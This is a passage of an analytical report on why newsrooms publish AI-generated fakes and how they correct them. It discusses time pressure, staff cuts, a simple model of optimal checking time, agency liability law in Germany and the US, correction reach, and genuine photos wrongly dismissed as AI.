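People who blame the errors on speed and cost argue that journalists already know how to check, but their employers don't give them the chance. Detectors, content credentials and verification training don't help an editor who has no time to use them. Simple checks would have caught many of the fakes. Someone at the Chicago Sun-Times only needed to search for one of the titles on its reading list, and someone in Ljubljana only needed to look for older copies of the flotilla picture.

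Several of the cases also show pressure for speed. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, Reuters let photographers skip the Beirut desk to move pictures faster, and ZDF added the fake clip of ICE officers during late changes. Kaptur describes a similar problem in the Iran war, when photographs were scarce, editors wanted them within minutes, and the usual checks loosened, so desks usually ran the first believable picture they received.

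This argument covers two problems with different remedies. When a newsroom rushes, people publish before they have finished checking, and an extra hour would help. Extra time doesn't help when a newsroom has too few staff to give anyone the job of checking, as with the Sun-Times supplement.

### Falling traffic and job cuts

Advertising income depends on visits, and news sites are quickly losing visits from search engines. Google Search sent hundreds of publishers 40% fewer readers in July 2026 than a year earlier, a fall twice as steep as the previous year's. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives these figures, which come from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers. But visits from people who went straight to a site or followed a privately shared link grew, according to *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For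 Publishers* (Southern, 2026).

Large news sites have lost traffic too. CNN's monthly visits from search fell from 124.4 million in July 2024 to 48.4 million in July 2026, according to *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic from 2024 peak* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Total visits to the 50 biggest American news sites fell by 37% over the same two years, and AI tools supplied only 0.4% of the remaining visits. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that traffic to top US news sites fell by about 30% between November 2024 and August 2026, and says the decline is driving layoffs and mergers.

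Those comparisons exaggerate the trend somewhat, because they start in busy months of a presidential election year. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that page views across all the publishers Chartbeat measures fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* calls this drop, from an average of 7.64 billion a week to 7.19 billion, a normal fluctuation. But both averages predate 2026, and managers also plan for the losses they expect. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that respondents to a Reuters Institute survey of 280 media leaders expected to lose another 43% of their search traffic within three years.

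In September 2026 the newspaper chain McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised staff at 17 American publications, about 30% of its workers in that union. The Miami Herald lost 32 posts, including its only video producer, according to the AP report *For U.S. newspapers, tough summer draws to a close with McClatchy chain's cuts* (Free Speech Center, 2026). The Charlotte Observer lost its only two investigative reporters. A McClatchy executive told staff that the company had invested in local reporters for five years but too few subscribers had responded. Ariane Lange, a reporter at McClatchy's Sacramento Bee, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* (2026) that AI is "clearly part of the plan moving forward". If so, the remaining editors may have more machine-written copy to check.

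The cuts at the Associated Press bear more directly on verification, because an agency editor can stop a picture before any client sees it. AP told ten photo editors they would lose their jobs in 2026, and moved 19 video producers' jobs from the US to India, according to their union. AP's executive editor, Julie Pace, told staff that the Indian hub would increase the number of production staff and improve speed and quality. An editor in India can run an image search as well as one in New York, but might be less likely to notice something wrong in a picture of a street in Ohio.

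These figures don't measure how many of the people who left had been checking anything. But losing a reporter can weaken verification even if the copy editors stay, because reporters do much of the checking at most newspapers. A reporter who has covered a council for ten years, for example, may recognise an invented councillor at once.

### Story counts and page-view targets

Managers can also reduce the time for checking by asking the same staff for more stories. In a 2024 email, a senior editor at the British publisher Reach suggested an average of eight stories a shift for reporters working in the office. HoldtheFrontPage's *Reach bosses in drive to increase journalists story volumes* quotes the email and says that Reach wanted more page views after Google and Facebook changed their algorithms. The figure was not an individual target and did not apply to reporters out on a story. In an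 eight-hour shift, it would leave an hour to find, write and check each article, so twenty minutes of verification would take a third of the time.

Reporters at the Mirror, a national newspaper that Reach owns, did have individual targets. According to Press Gazette, these ranged from 250,000 to one million page views a month, and managers offered advice to anyone who fell short. Reporters with such targets can still check their stories, but a false story gets as many page views as a true one until somebody finds the mistake, and a story that a reporter checks and drops gets none.

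Reach has since changed its strategy. Its *Trading Update* (2026) reports that digital revenue fell 8.1% in the first quarter of the year and print revenue 6.6%. Reach's chief executive, Piers North, says in Press Gazette's *Reach moves away from volume as traffic revenue and share price plunge* that the company's future will be "less about volume and more about original content". *Hearst starts with 'why' as journalists asked to produce fewer articles* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Hearst has also asked its journalists to write fewer articles. Fewer articles would give each reporter more time to check only if the publishers don't cut staff at the same rate.

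Publishers can also save money by running one article in many newspapers. *The hollowing out of local newspapers* (Bisiani, Gulyas and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reach's local titles over time, found that the company's regional hubs, which produce material for several papers, had made the papers' content more alike. A careful editor at a hub could protect every paper it serves, but if that editor misses a fake, all of them may publish it without a local desk looking at it separately.

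### How fast one outlet follows another

The most detailed evidence on speed comes from *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017), which covers about 2.5 million documents that 86 French news organisations put online in 2013. Software grouped documents about the same event, producing 25,215 events, and then looked for passages that matched earlier ones word for word.

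After one outlet published a story, a second followed within 22 minutes in half of the cases, within about four minutes in a quarter, and within six seconds in a tenth. The average was 169 minutes because some stories took hours to spread. When a news agency had broken the story, the median delay fell to 11 minutes, and in 5% of those cases it was a second or less. Some websites posted agency material automatically, so nobody there could have checked it before it appeared.

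A short gap doesn't prove that the second outlet copied the first, because two reporters at the same press conference may finish within minutes of each other. About 85% of the events began with material open to everyone, such as a government announcement or a football match. The matching text is better evidence of copying. Only 32.6% of the content was original. The average share of original text was about 26% among the fastest 5% of articles and about 40% among the slowest. Excluding copying from agencies, which the outlets pay for, only 3.4% of documents named the competitor whose text they had used.

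Copying spreads errors as well as facts, but Cagé and colleagues did not measure errors. A website that reprints an accurate agency report in four seconds is accurate too. The study also covers only text, so it can't show how fast newsrooms pass on pictures, and it left out two thirds of the documents because they didn't belong to any widely covered event. (Cagé joined the board of AFP, whose reports many of these outlets were copying, in November 2015, before the study came out.)

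The same data give publishers a commercial reason to slow down. An article with 50 percentage points more original text got about 40% more shares on Facebook than others about the same event. Original material was only about a third of what the outlets published but, by the researchers' estimate, between 45% and 61% of what people read, so the first outlet to repeat someone else's story does not get all the readers. Readers may have been responding to better reporting in general, and original reporting can still contain mistakes.

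### How long it pays to check

A simple model with invented numbers can help separate the effects of rivals, staffing and the penalty for mistakes.

Suppose that an editor can check a picture for *t* minutes before publishing it. Being first is worth *V*, but rivals publish at a rate *h*, so after *t* minutes that value has shrunk to *V*·exp(−*ht*). The picture has an initial chance *p* of being fake, and running a fake costs *L*. Checks find fakes at a rate *k*, so the expected loss shrinks to *pL*·exp(−*kt*). The editor's expected payoff is

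*V*·exp(−*ht*) − *pL*·exp(−*kt*)

For example, if *V* is 1 and *L* is 20, the loss from publishing a fake is twenty times the gain from a scoop. With *h* at 0.02, a rival takes 50 minutes on average to publish, and with *k* at 0.10, the checks take ten minutes on average to expose a fake. If *p* is 0.05, an editor who published immediately would gain nothing overall, because the expected loss of 0.05 × 20 would equal the value of being first.

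Waiting pays as long as another minute of checking avoids more loss than it gives up in value. The two are equal when *hV*·exp(−*ht*) = *kpL*·exp(−*kt*), which gives a best time of

*t* = ln(*kpL*/*hV*)/(*k* − *h*)

With these numbers, that is ln(5)/0.08, or about 20 minutes. About seven fakes per 1,000 pictures would still get through, compared with 50 if nobody checked.

| Change to the illustration | Best checking time | Fakes published per 1,000 pictures |
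|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 7 |
| Rivals publish twice as fast | 15 minutes | 11 |
| A published fake costs half as much | 11 minutes | 16 |
| Checks find fakes half as fast | 31 minutes | 11 |
| The editor thinks one picture in 1,000 is fake, when one in 20 is | None | 50 |

Faster rivals shorten the checks, as critics of speed would expect, but halving the penalty for a mistake shortens them more. When rivals are fast, the value of being first soon disappears, and an editor who has already been beaten to the story may as well keep checking. A smaller penalty gives no such reason to wait. Legal protection for publishers who rely on an agency lowers *L*, so it also tends to shorten the checks.

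A newsroom that loses half its checkers might find fakes half as fast. In the illustration, its best checking time rises from 20 minutes per picture to 31, and it then lets through as many fakes as the newsroom with faster rivals. If its managers insist on the old 20 minutes, about 18 fakes per 1,000 get through. This case is closest to what critics of cost-cutting describe, in which a smaller staff has to work at the old pace. If checks become slower than the competition (*k* below *h*), the formula no longer gives a best time, and the editor should publish at once if *V* is greater than *pL* and otherwise drop the picture.

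The last row of the table has little to do with haste. An editor who believes Kaptur's estimate that the chain of trust holds for 99.9% of agency pictures would set *p* at 0.001. The first minute of checking would then lose about ten times as much value as it saved, so the best choice would be to publish without checking. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile only if the editor thinks more than one picture in 100 is fake. German editors who used SalamPix pictures may have acted sensibly, given what they believed about the supplier.

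Lower search traffic could even give editors more time to check. If most of the reward for being first is a burst of clicks from Google, that reward shrinks as the clicks disappear, and halving *V* raises the best checking time to about 29 minutes. But the publisher also loses money it could have spent on checkers.

The French data give a rough idea of a realistic *h*. If rivals publish at a constant rate, a median gap of 22 minutes means an *h* of about 0.03, and the best checking time is about 17 minutes. The rate isn't really constant, since the average gap was so much longer than the median. Checks don't find fakes at a steady rate either. An image search takes a minute and catches many recycled pictures, while the tenth check may take an hour and find nothing.

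### What research says about speed and accuracy

Economists who have built fuller models disagree about the effect of competition. In *Competition and Errors in Breaking News*, Shahanaghi (2022) models outlets that are each waiting for a source to confirm a story. An outlet can publish before the confirmation arrives, and readers can't tell whether the outlet has it. If the story turns out to be false, the outlet is penalized.

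When the penalty is small enough, even an outlet with no rivals will sometimes publish an unconfirmed story. Readers judge it by its usual standards, so on any given day it can skip the check and still be believed. Competition makes this worse because outlets hurry for fear that another will publish first. Once one has published, the others take its report as a sign that the story is true and follow without confirming it. This may be how Weber's picture of Maduro appeared on several Balkan news sites on the same day.

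Shahanaghi also links thin staffing to haste. An outlet that is slow to confirm stories expects its rivals to beat it, so it is more tempted to publish early. A newspaper that cuts its staff may therefore become hastier even if its deadlines stay the same.

In *The newsroom dilemma*, Pant and Trombetta (2025) conclude instead that a good outlet has more reason to wait when readers can compare it with a rival. In their model, two outlets each privately receive early information, which may be wrong, and can publish at once or pay to find out the truth. Weak outlets can't do the research, so they always publish immediately. Readers don't know how long either outlet spent on a story, but they can see which published first, and they come to associate waiting with quality.

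The value of the scoop determines which effect is stronger. Competition leads outlets to publish urgent news, such as a terrorist attack, faster, and to do more research on stories that can wait. Pant and Trombetta also find that better early information can reduce research, because readers give an outlet less credit for checking a story that was easy to get right at the first attempt. Their argument depends on readers noticing which outlet published first, and people who arrive from a search result or read a chatbot's summary may not notice.

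Real newsrooms made serious mistakes in haste before generative AI. Pant and Trombetta cite the New York Post's front page of April 2013, which suggested that two innocent men had carried out the Boston Marathon bombing. In 2008 Bloomberg wrongly reported that United Airlines was filing for bankruptcy, and the airline's shares fell by 75% before the correction. Shahanaghi mentions that in 2019 ABC News presented footage of a machine-gun event in the United States as air strikes in Syria. These examples show that fast reports can be badly wrong, but not how much more often they are wrong than slow ones.

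There are few statistics on that question. In a 2020 American survey that Shahanaghi cites, 53% of respondents said that news breaking too quickly was a major source of errors. But the public can't easily know what happens inside a newsroom, and many people would probably give that answer whatever the true cause. Journalists in the role-playing study of the DeFake detector also used the tool differently under time pressure, but that study was small and was about how they used software.

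Pant and Trombetta point to research by Beth Knobel as a reason for optimism. She found that the share of watchdog reporting in a sample of nine American newspapers rose between 1991 and 2011, especially after 2006, when fast internet connections were spreading. Time-consuming work evidently survived the first years of online competition. But the share can rise while the total falls if a shrinking newspaper drops other coverage first. The data also end long before the latest cuts.

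Some evidence suggests that errors involving AI are becoming more common. A 2026 survey by Lars Bauernschmitt of Hochschule Hannover, a German university, questioned 534 people across the picture industry. According to Kaptur, it found that 23.6% of media outlets had published AI-generated content by accident, up from 18.6% a year earlier. The rise coincides with the fall in traffic, but also with better image generators and a larger supply of fakes. Outlets may also have become better at discovering their mistakes. None of the studies above isolated the effect of time, which would require giving similar editors the same mixture of real and fake items with different deadlines, then counting the fakes each group passed.

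### Errors with no deadline

Haste explains very little about why Wired published the Margaux Blanchard feature. No rival was about to publish an article on couples who marry in Minecraft, and Wired could have held the feature for a month. The magazine also had the staff and the rules for a proper fact-check, but did not do one for a writer who seemed reliable.

The errors at Business Insider are even harder to blame on a rush, because it removed 38 essays by several supposed authors, too many to have been accepted in one busy afternoon. At Wired and the Mississippi Free Press, editors had days or weeks to ask who the author was before the payment details made them suspicious.

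In the illustrative model, an editor with no rivals would never stop checking, because waiting carries no penalty. Real editors stop because checkers' time costs money. If each minute of it costs *c* and *h* is zero, the best checking time becomes ln(*kpL*/*c*)/*k*. With *c* at 0.02 and the other numbers unchanged, this is about 16 minutes, not much less than in the breaking-news example. If *c* is 0.1 or more, it is zero. Cost alone can therefore lead an editor to publish a feature unchecked.

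The Sun-Times reading list fits that explanation well. A summer supplement is planned well ahead, and a list of novels is not breaking news. Buying a supplement is presumably cheaper than producing one, but having an editor check every entry would use up much of the saving.

Science writing often allows more time than daily news, but most of the outlets that Borel and colleagues surveyed did not assign checking to designated fact-checkers. A lack of money does not always explain a failure, though. Outrider could afford $1,000 for an article by Victoria Goldiee, and probably trusted her because of her earlier bylines. The Florida weekly that ran the Hoskins column trusted a familiar supplier.

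Even in breaking news, haste explains why some errors are published better than why they go uncorrected. A deadline may explain why British newspapers used the earthquake pictures on the first day, but not why the Daily Express still had one of them up twelve days later, or why nobody questioned the Mahabad picture for more than three years. In both cases there was time to look again, but no one had a reason to or was responsible for doing so.

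The New York Times had far less time when the supposed first pictures of Maduro's arrest appeared, but it had specialists to ask. The Grind, a much smaller publication, instead postponed its food issue to get more time. A monthly or quarterly magazine can delay more easily than an agency covering a war, whose clients may have no use for a late picture.

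## Who has to check and how mistakes are corrected

The fake picture from Mahabad went unnoticed for years partly because every company that handled it could regard checking as someone else's job. After the SalamPix scandal, German picture agencies and their customers began to argue about who was responsible. BVPA, the agencies' association, met people from across the industry on 5 June 2026 and published its position that month. The association says that agencies check a picture's origin, metadata and plausibility, but that picture desks remain responsible for verifying it and deciding whether to publish it. Picture desks could reasonably have expected more, because the German news agency dpa, which runs the marketplace Picture Alliance, describes the images its customers look for as "always reliable and verified".

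### Agency privilege in Germany

Press laws in most German states require journalists to check the content, origin and truth of news before publishing it, with the care that the circumstances demand. In *Publizistische Sorgfalt*, a chapter of a press-law handbook, Hoene explains that journalists can meet this duty even if the story turns out to be wrong. Courts expect more care when a mistake could seriously harm someone. They may accept less when the public needs the news quickly, but not because a newsroom wants to be first. A newsroom usually can't defend itself by pointing out that another newspaper had already printed the story.

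Agency reports are an exception, because a principle called agency privilege generally allows a newsroom to publish a report from a reputable news agency without checking whether it is true. Courts established this principle mainly because no newsroom could cover the day's events if it had to research every agency report again. In return, the agency must check its reports properly and may be liable to anyone harmed by them.

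During the 2002 German election campaign, a news agency distributed an interview in which an image consultant claimed that the chancellor dyed his hair. The agency made no attempt to substantiate the claim, lost in the Hamburg courts, and argued that a news agency should not have to meet such high standards. Scheuer (2003), in *Constitutional Court Discusses News Agencies' Duty of Care*, reports that the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the argument and declined to take the case. The judges took into account that some media publish agency reports without further editing, which makes the agency's check the only one.

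The privilege ends when a newsroom has a concrete reason to doubt a report. A kill notice is such a reason, and Kaptur points out that the newsroom must then remove the item quickly. The privilege covers only the truth of the report, so a newsroom still has to decide whether it may name the people involved.

It is doubtful whether agency privilege covers pictures. Baig and Kietzmann describe it as applying to images and video, and Kaptur applies it to the SalamPix case. But Hoene, citing a 1961 ruling, writes that the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, does not recognise it for photographs from picture agencies. An agency can't know how each customer will use a picture, so if someone agreed to pose in underwear for a fashion supplement, for example, a newsroom that wants the photograph for a different kind of story has to check that the consent covers that use, even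 if a well-known agency sold the picture without restrictions.

This reasoning suits disputes about consent and captions better than disputes about fakes. An agency knows less than its customer about the headline that will appear above a picture, but it usually knows more about where the picture came from. A court might therefore let a newsroom trust an agency on whether a photograph is genuine. Without such a ruling, a picture editor who relies on agency privilege takes a legal risk.

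Even without the privilege, a newsroom isn't automatically at fault when it publishes a fake. Hoene says journalists must check for false news that they could expose with little effort. But they often lack the means to expose subtler fakes, such as those a foreign intelligence service makes about events out of public view, and in that case they don't breach their duty by publishing them. The SalamPix pictures probably included both kinds. The Tehran street scene was easy to expose, but Der Spiegel hired a forensics company to assess the portrait of Khamenei and his son.

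The law may also give newsrooms little reason to check many of these pictures, because often nobody could sue over them. The rulings mostly concern people whose reputation or privacy a report has damaged. A fake picture of an aircraft carrier damages nobody's reputation or privacy, and readers who believed it would struggle to show a loss.

### The American wire service defense

American courts have a similar rule for material from news agencies (wire services). Under the older common law, a newspaper that repeated a defamatory statement could be liable even if it named its source. *Everything Old Is New Again, Part MDCCCXI* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the 1933 Florida ruling that protected newspapers when they reprinted an "apparently authentic news dispatch" from a generally reliable agency.

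Later courts gave much the same reasons as the German courts. *Newspaper escapes liability over wire service story*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that a Michigan court held that no local news organisation could verify every agency story and still provide up-to-the-minute news. In Massachusetts, Kenneth Appleby brought about 94 separate actions over reports of a criminal investigation that had ended in his conviction. In *Appleby v. Daily Hampshire Gazette*, Chief Justice Hennessey agreed with a lower court that four of the newspapers could reasonably rely on a reputable wire service. The Committee argued in a 2019 brief, *Smith v Palisades News*, that this defence matters most to smaller newsrooms.

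Digital Media Law Project's *Wire Service Defense* lists four conditions for using the defence. The item must come from a reputable agency, the newsroom must not know it is false, nothing in the item itself may give reason to doubt it, and the newsroom must not substantially alter it. Some states don't recognise the defence. Because of the condition about alterations, an editor who rewrites a story may lose protection that reprinting it unchanged would have kept. Editors can still check a story without rewriting it, but the rule gives a busy newsroom another reason to leave agency copy alone.

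### The liability letters

Kaptur reports that some German magazines have begun asking their agencies to sign letters accepting full liability if a fake gets through. It doesn't name the magazines or quote a letter.

The publishers have a good argument, because an agency chooses its suppliers, can ask them for a photographer's original files, and can drop any that refuse. A magazine has usually never dealt with the photographer. One careful check at Abaca would have protected every customer further down the chain, while each German outlet would otherwise have had to do the same check itself. It makes sense to hold whoever can most easily prevent a mistake responsible for it. Journalists have also lost some trust in agencies. Bayer and Scharfenberg (2026), in *Wird OSINT-Journalismus jetzt überflüssig?!*, a conference presentation by journalists from DW and the Süddeutsche Zeitung, conclude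 from the SalamPix case that not even agencies can be relied on.

Paul Melcher argues on Kaptur that the letters would make matters worse. He says shared responsibility gives everyone a reason to check, but if one company carries all of it, the others stop looking closely. He also thinks the letters are aimed at the wrong companies, because agencies are the cleanest link in the chain. Only two of the twelve German agencies that disclosed their holdings offered any AI images, which made up 0.015% of the agencies' combined catalogue. Melcher also cites Lars Bauernschmitt's survey, in which nearly a quarter of media outlets had published AI-generated content by accident and 56.6% planned to use AI-generated images or video deliberately, up from 46.2% a year earlier.

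The figures don't establish that. An outlet that unknowingly published a SalamPix picture could be part of that quarter, even though an agency supplied the picture. The 0.015% presumably covers only AI images the agencies knew about, so it would leave out fakes they were selling as photographs. Deliberately using a labelled AI illustration also differs from failing to notice a fake. The title page of Bauernschmitt (2026), in *Image Market*, lists BVPA among ten partner associations and describes the survey as "powered by dpa / picture alliance". That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the agencies have an interest in how people read them.

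Melcher's point about incentives is stronger. But nobody examined the SalamPix pictures for months, even though responsibility was shared. If several companies share the loss from a fake, each has less reason to pay for checks, much as a smaller penalty shortened the best checking time in the earlier illustration. He also exaggerates how much the letters would let publishers relax, because readers who see a fake in a magazine will blame the magazine, whatever its contract with the agency says.

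A letter is also of little use if the agency that signed it can't pay, and a small agency might not be able to. A larger one would probably raise its prices or drop suppliers it couldn't easily check. BVPA says that nobody can guarantee every picture and that customers who expect higher standards must pay for them. This is self-interested but hard to dispute, since the extra checks take time.

Agencies and picture desks could divide the work according to what each can see. An agency is better placed to identify the photographer and examine original files. A picture desk knows which few pictures it will publish, so it can enlarge those and compare them with the story. The agency could then list the checks it had made, as AP did for eyewitness video in 2012. Bayer and Scharfenberg ask what "verified" means, which a desk can't learn from a picture credit. dpa (2026) generally prohibits AI-generated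 photos and videos in its own news, but Picture Alliance holds more than 300 million photos and videos, some of them from partners such as Abaca. A desk that sees "Picture Alliance" in a credit can't tell whether a dpa journalist has looked at the picture.

### Supplements and syndicated columns

The same gap exists in text when a newspaper buys finished articles. The Sun-Times relied on King Features for its summer reading list, and the Florida weekly that ran the Hoskins column relied on PeaceVoice.

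Courts protect newspapers that reprint news agency reports because newspapers can't research all the day's news in time. That reason is weak for a summer supplement, which isn't urgent, or an opinion column, which can usually wait until someone has telephoned the author. It is also unclear whether a features syndicate counts as a news agency. The Digital Media Law Project says courts have not settled how broadly the term "reputable news agency" in the American defence applies online.

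The German courts' reasoning in the hair case would place a heavy duty on the syndicate, which knows that many customers will print its material unchanged. For a reading list, the syndicate could search for each title once for every newspaper. The newspaper would still need someone to ask whether the syndicate had done so and to spot-check a few titles. If a tenth of the books on a list were invented, checking five at random would catch at least one fake about 41% of the time, and checking 20 would do so about 88% of the time.

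Under European labelling rules, journalistic items don't need an AI label if they were appropriately checked before publication and an editorial office takes responsibility for them, according to the German government's summary, *Neue Transparenzpflichten für KI in Deutschland*. A publisher that printed an AI-written supplement without reading it would find it hard to claim this exemption.

### How a warning travels

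An agency sends a kill notice only to its own customers. The Dutch agency ANP warned RTL Nieuws, but German newsrooms had bought their SalamPix pictures elsewhere. The Decoder reports that ANP's decision to block SalamPix triggered the German investigation, and that Picture Alliance, Imago and ddp blocked the supplier later. DW searched its own coverage after the first news reports. German newsrooms therefore seem to have learned about the fakes at least as much from news reports as from kill notices.

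After a warning arrives, each newsroom still has to find every place where it used the picture, including its app and old articles. It can replace the picture on its website in a few minutes, but it can't recall a printed magazine or delete other people's screenshots.

Pictures from social media have no kill notice. Fact-checkers had exposed the fake image of Maduro's cell in January, but nobody had a duty to tell the Taiwanese outlets that published it in March. Freelance articles have the same problem. Wired's retraction did not prompt other publications to remove Margaux Blanchard's work, and PS replaced Victoria Goldiee's articles with vague notes that would not have warned another editor about her. Editors could privately warn each other more often, but wrongly accusing a freelancer of fraud carries legal risks.

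### What readers learned from the corrections

RTL Nieuws gave its reason for removing each picture, so a reader who remembered one could find out it was fake. DW removed every SalamPix picture it had used and put a correction under each article it changed, which also helps people who find an old article through search.

Fox News Digital quickly rewrote its story about food-stamp recipients but explained much less. Techdirt's *Fox News Fell For AI-Generated Rage Bait* reports that the rewritten story kept the same web address and original timestamp. The new version was much shorter and left out conservative commentators who had also believed the AI-generated videos. It still referred to "the same woman" making complaints, although she did not exist.

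An editor's note at the bottom said that the article had reported on apparently AI-generated videos "without noting that". Techdirt is openly hostile to Fox, but its objection to the note is sound. The original story depended on the women being real, so adding a label could not correct it. DePaolo reports in *‘Gobsmacking’: Media Industry Observers Call Out Fox News’s Website for Getting Duped* that the CNN journalist Andrew Kaczynski posted screenshots of the old and new headlines side by side. Someone with only the link would have struggled to work out what Fox had first published.

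Reusing the address takes people who follow an old link to the corrected version, which is better than leaving the false one online. Fox could also have opened the page with a plain statement that it had mistaken AI-generated videos for footage of real people.

ZDF's first correction was also misleading. heise online reports that on Monday the broadcaster put an edited version of its ICE report online without the AI scene. A caption said only that the video had been changed "for editorial reasons", while a separate statement blamed a technical error for the missing label. But if the missing label had been the only fault, ZDF could have restored it. On Tuesday it withdrew the report and promised a correction in that evening's "heute journal". This was a much better way to reach viewers who had seen the fake, because the programme's regular viewers might never look at a corrections page.

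### How many readers a correction can reach

Melcher sees hope in the SalamPix case because people in the industry found the fakes, traced them and withdrew them. He calls correction after publication a weaker guarantee than anyone would like, but perhaps the most realistic one available. German law makes a similar concession by requiring careful checks rather than perfect accuracy.

The later a correction comes, the fewer readers it protects. The accounts of the DW, Fox and ZDF corrections don't give audience figures, but suppose that the rate at which people open an article halves every *H* hours. If the newsroom corrects it after *T* hours, the share of its eventual readers who have yet to open it is 2^(−*T*/*H*).

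| Delay before correction | Readers still to come if visits halve every 12 hours | Readers still to come if visits halve every three days |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 94% | 99% |
| One day | 25% | 79% |
| Two days | 6% | 63% |
| Twelve days | Almost none | 6% |

At least one of the fake earthquake pictures stayed on the Daily Express site for twelve days. An old article can gain new readers when its subject returns to the news, but even a prompt correction on the page mostly reaches people who never saw the fake. Few of the people the fake misled have any reason to open the article again. To reach them, a newsroom has to publish the correction where they saw the mistake, such as in the same programme or through an alert from the same app.

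Melcher's argument also relies on fakes that somebody found. DW's fact-checkers looked at the Mahabad picture only after other newsrooms had discredited its supplier. Correction would be a better safeguard if newsrooms searched for mistakes without waiting for a tip, for example by thoroughly rechecking a random sample of their published pictures. If a newsroom rechecked 300 pictures this way and found no fakes, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its published pictures were fakes of a kind its checkers could recognise.

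## When genuine material is doubted or rejected

A newsroom that checks harder to keep out fakes will also doubt more genuine material. These errors are hard to count because a genuine picture that an editor rejects usually leaves no public trace. The best-documented cases involve pictures that newsrooms published and outsiders then called fake.

### A crowd in Tehran

On 9 March 2026 The New York Times published Arash Khamooshi's photograph of a huge crowd in Tehran celebrating the choice of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader. The same day, an X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said the picture was fabricated. According to TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*, the account cited uniform noise across the crowd, unusually clean areas around a fountain, and flags spread so evenly that they seemed to have been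 copied and pasted.

Forensic analysts do look for such things, but they need the original file. Indicator's *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving* pointed out that the Institute had run at least some of its tests on screenshots of an Instagram post. Screenshots add compression marks unrelated to how the original was made. The Institute also published a "normal map", a technique from 3D graphics that turns changes in brightness into coloured patterns and can't detect AI. Its thread got more than 600,000 views, according to *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026).

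Two days later a spokesperson for the newspaper said Khamooshi had taken the "genuine image" on 9 March and the analysis misrepresented ordinary compression. PolitiFact also found the picture authentic. A content credential would have let outsiders check the published file for themselves, but an Instagram screenshot would not have contained it.

Earlier that month, an X user had challenged Erfan Kouchari's photographs of victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran, citing coloured "heatmaps" and answers from Gemini and ChatGPT. Two specialists consulted by anlen and Alimardani said the heatmaps did not look like real forensic output, and one thought AI had made them. Kouchari posted his originals beside the published versions, which he had heavily processed but which showed the same people in the same positions. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had captured the scene seconds later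 from another angle.

Both men's pictures reached foreign newsrooms through Abaca, the French agency that also distributed the SalamPix fakes. An editor who reacted to that scandal by refusing every Iranian picture from Abaca would have lost these as well.

Visible faults can mislead people too. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how social media users accused Saeed Ismail, a young man raising money for food in Gaza, of being an AI creation because the lettering on his blanket was garbled. The blanket was real, and misspelled English is common on mass-produced textiles. In another case, somebody used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a genuine photograph from Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. The altered picture circulated as proof that images of Palestinian victims were fake. A checker who finds an obvious fake should still look for a genuine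 original.

### When "edited with AI" doesn't mean "false"

On 28 November 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, posted a photograph of himself watching a football game with his father. OpenAI's verification tool found a SynthID watermark in it. Khanna explained he had used AI to blur family photos visible in the picture for privacy, and posted a second version with those photos blocked out instead. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that the second version had no watermark and that Hive's detector rated it unlikely to be AI-generated.

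The tool correctly flagged the file, because Khanna had used AI on it, but a journalist who reported that the family scene was invented would have been wrong.

Some media outlets published a picture of an American pilot in Kuwait kneeling in front of a local man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot appeared to have four fingers on each hand, and the file contained Google's watermark. But AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) describes a video of the same scene, satellite images that confirmed the location, and an earlier, blurry copy of the picture on Telegram. Someone had apparently used AI to sharpen the blurry copy, and the software had added false detail to the pilot's face. An outlet that only called the picture "AI-generated" would have led readers to doubt a real event. It could have published the blurry version instead.

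Sharpening can also change what people think happened. Someone used AI to enhance a grainy frame from a genuine video of the shooting of Alex Pretti. He was holding a phone, but some people who saw the enhanced frame thought it was a weapon.

A checker therefore has to establish separately whether someone used AI and whether the picture and its caption are true.

| Item | Did someone use AI on it? | Is what it shows true? |
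|---|---|---|
| Khanna's family photograph | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot in Kuwait | Yes | The scene appears real, but some details are invented |
| The fire near Erbil airport | Yes | There was a fire, but a much smaller one |
| Weber's picture of Maduro | Yes | No, the scene is invented |
| Children's graves in Minab | No | Yes, although some people called the photograph AI-generated |
| French armoured vehicles "in Odesa" | No | No, someone filmed them in Poland |

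Enhancing genuine photographs with AI can harm the people it is meant to help. In *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, Alimardani (2026) writes that people used AI to alter photographs of real Iranian women prisoners until the photographs looked manufactured, and posted them alongside wholly generated images. She argues that this made the women's cases harder to defend.

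### Does crying "deepfake" work?

The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when people know that fakes are common. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured this advantage in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician saying something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw no response from the politician. Others saw an invented reply that called the report false and either stressed how widespread misinformation was or blamed political opponents.

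When the reports were written, politicians who falsely claimed they were misinformation gained 0.17 standard deviations in support if they stressed misinformation itself and 0.21 if they blamed their opponents. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. The false claims mostly failed against video, where support rose significantly in only one of four comparisons, the November 2022 test of blaming opponents, with a gain of 0.14 standard deviations.

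Some of this dividend may come from denial itself. In a separate experiment, a claim of misinformation did only slightly better than a plain denial, and the difference was not statistically significant. Claims of misinformation also didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Schiff and colleagues found in another experiment that fact-checking could remove the politician's gain, which is a good reason for newsrooms to explain how they verified a disputed item.

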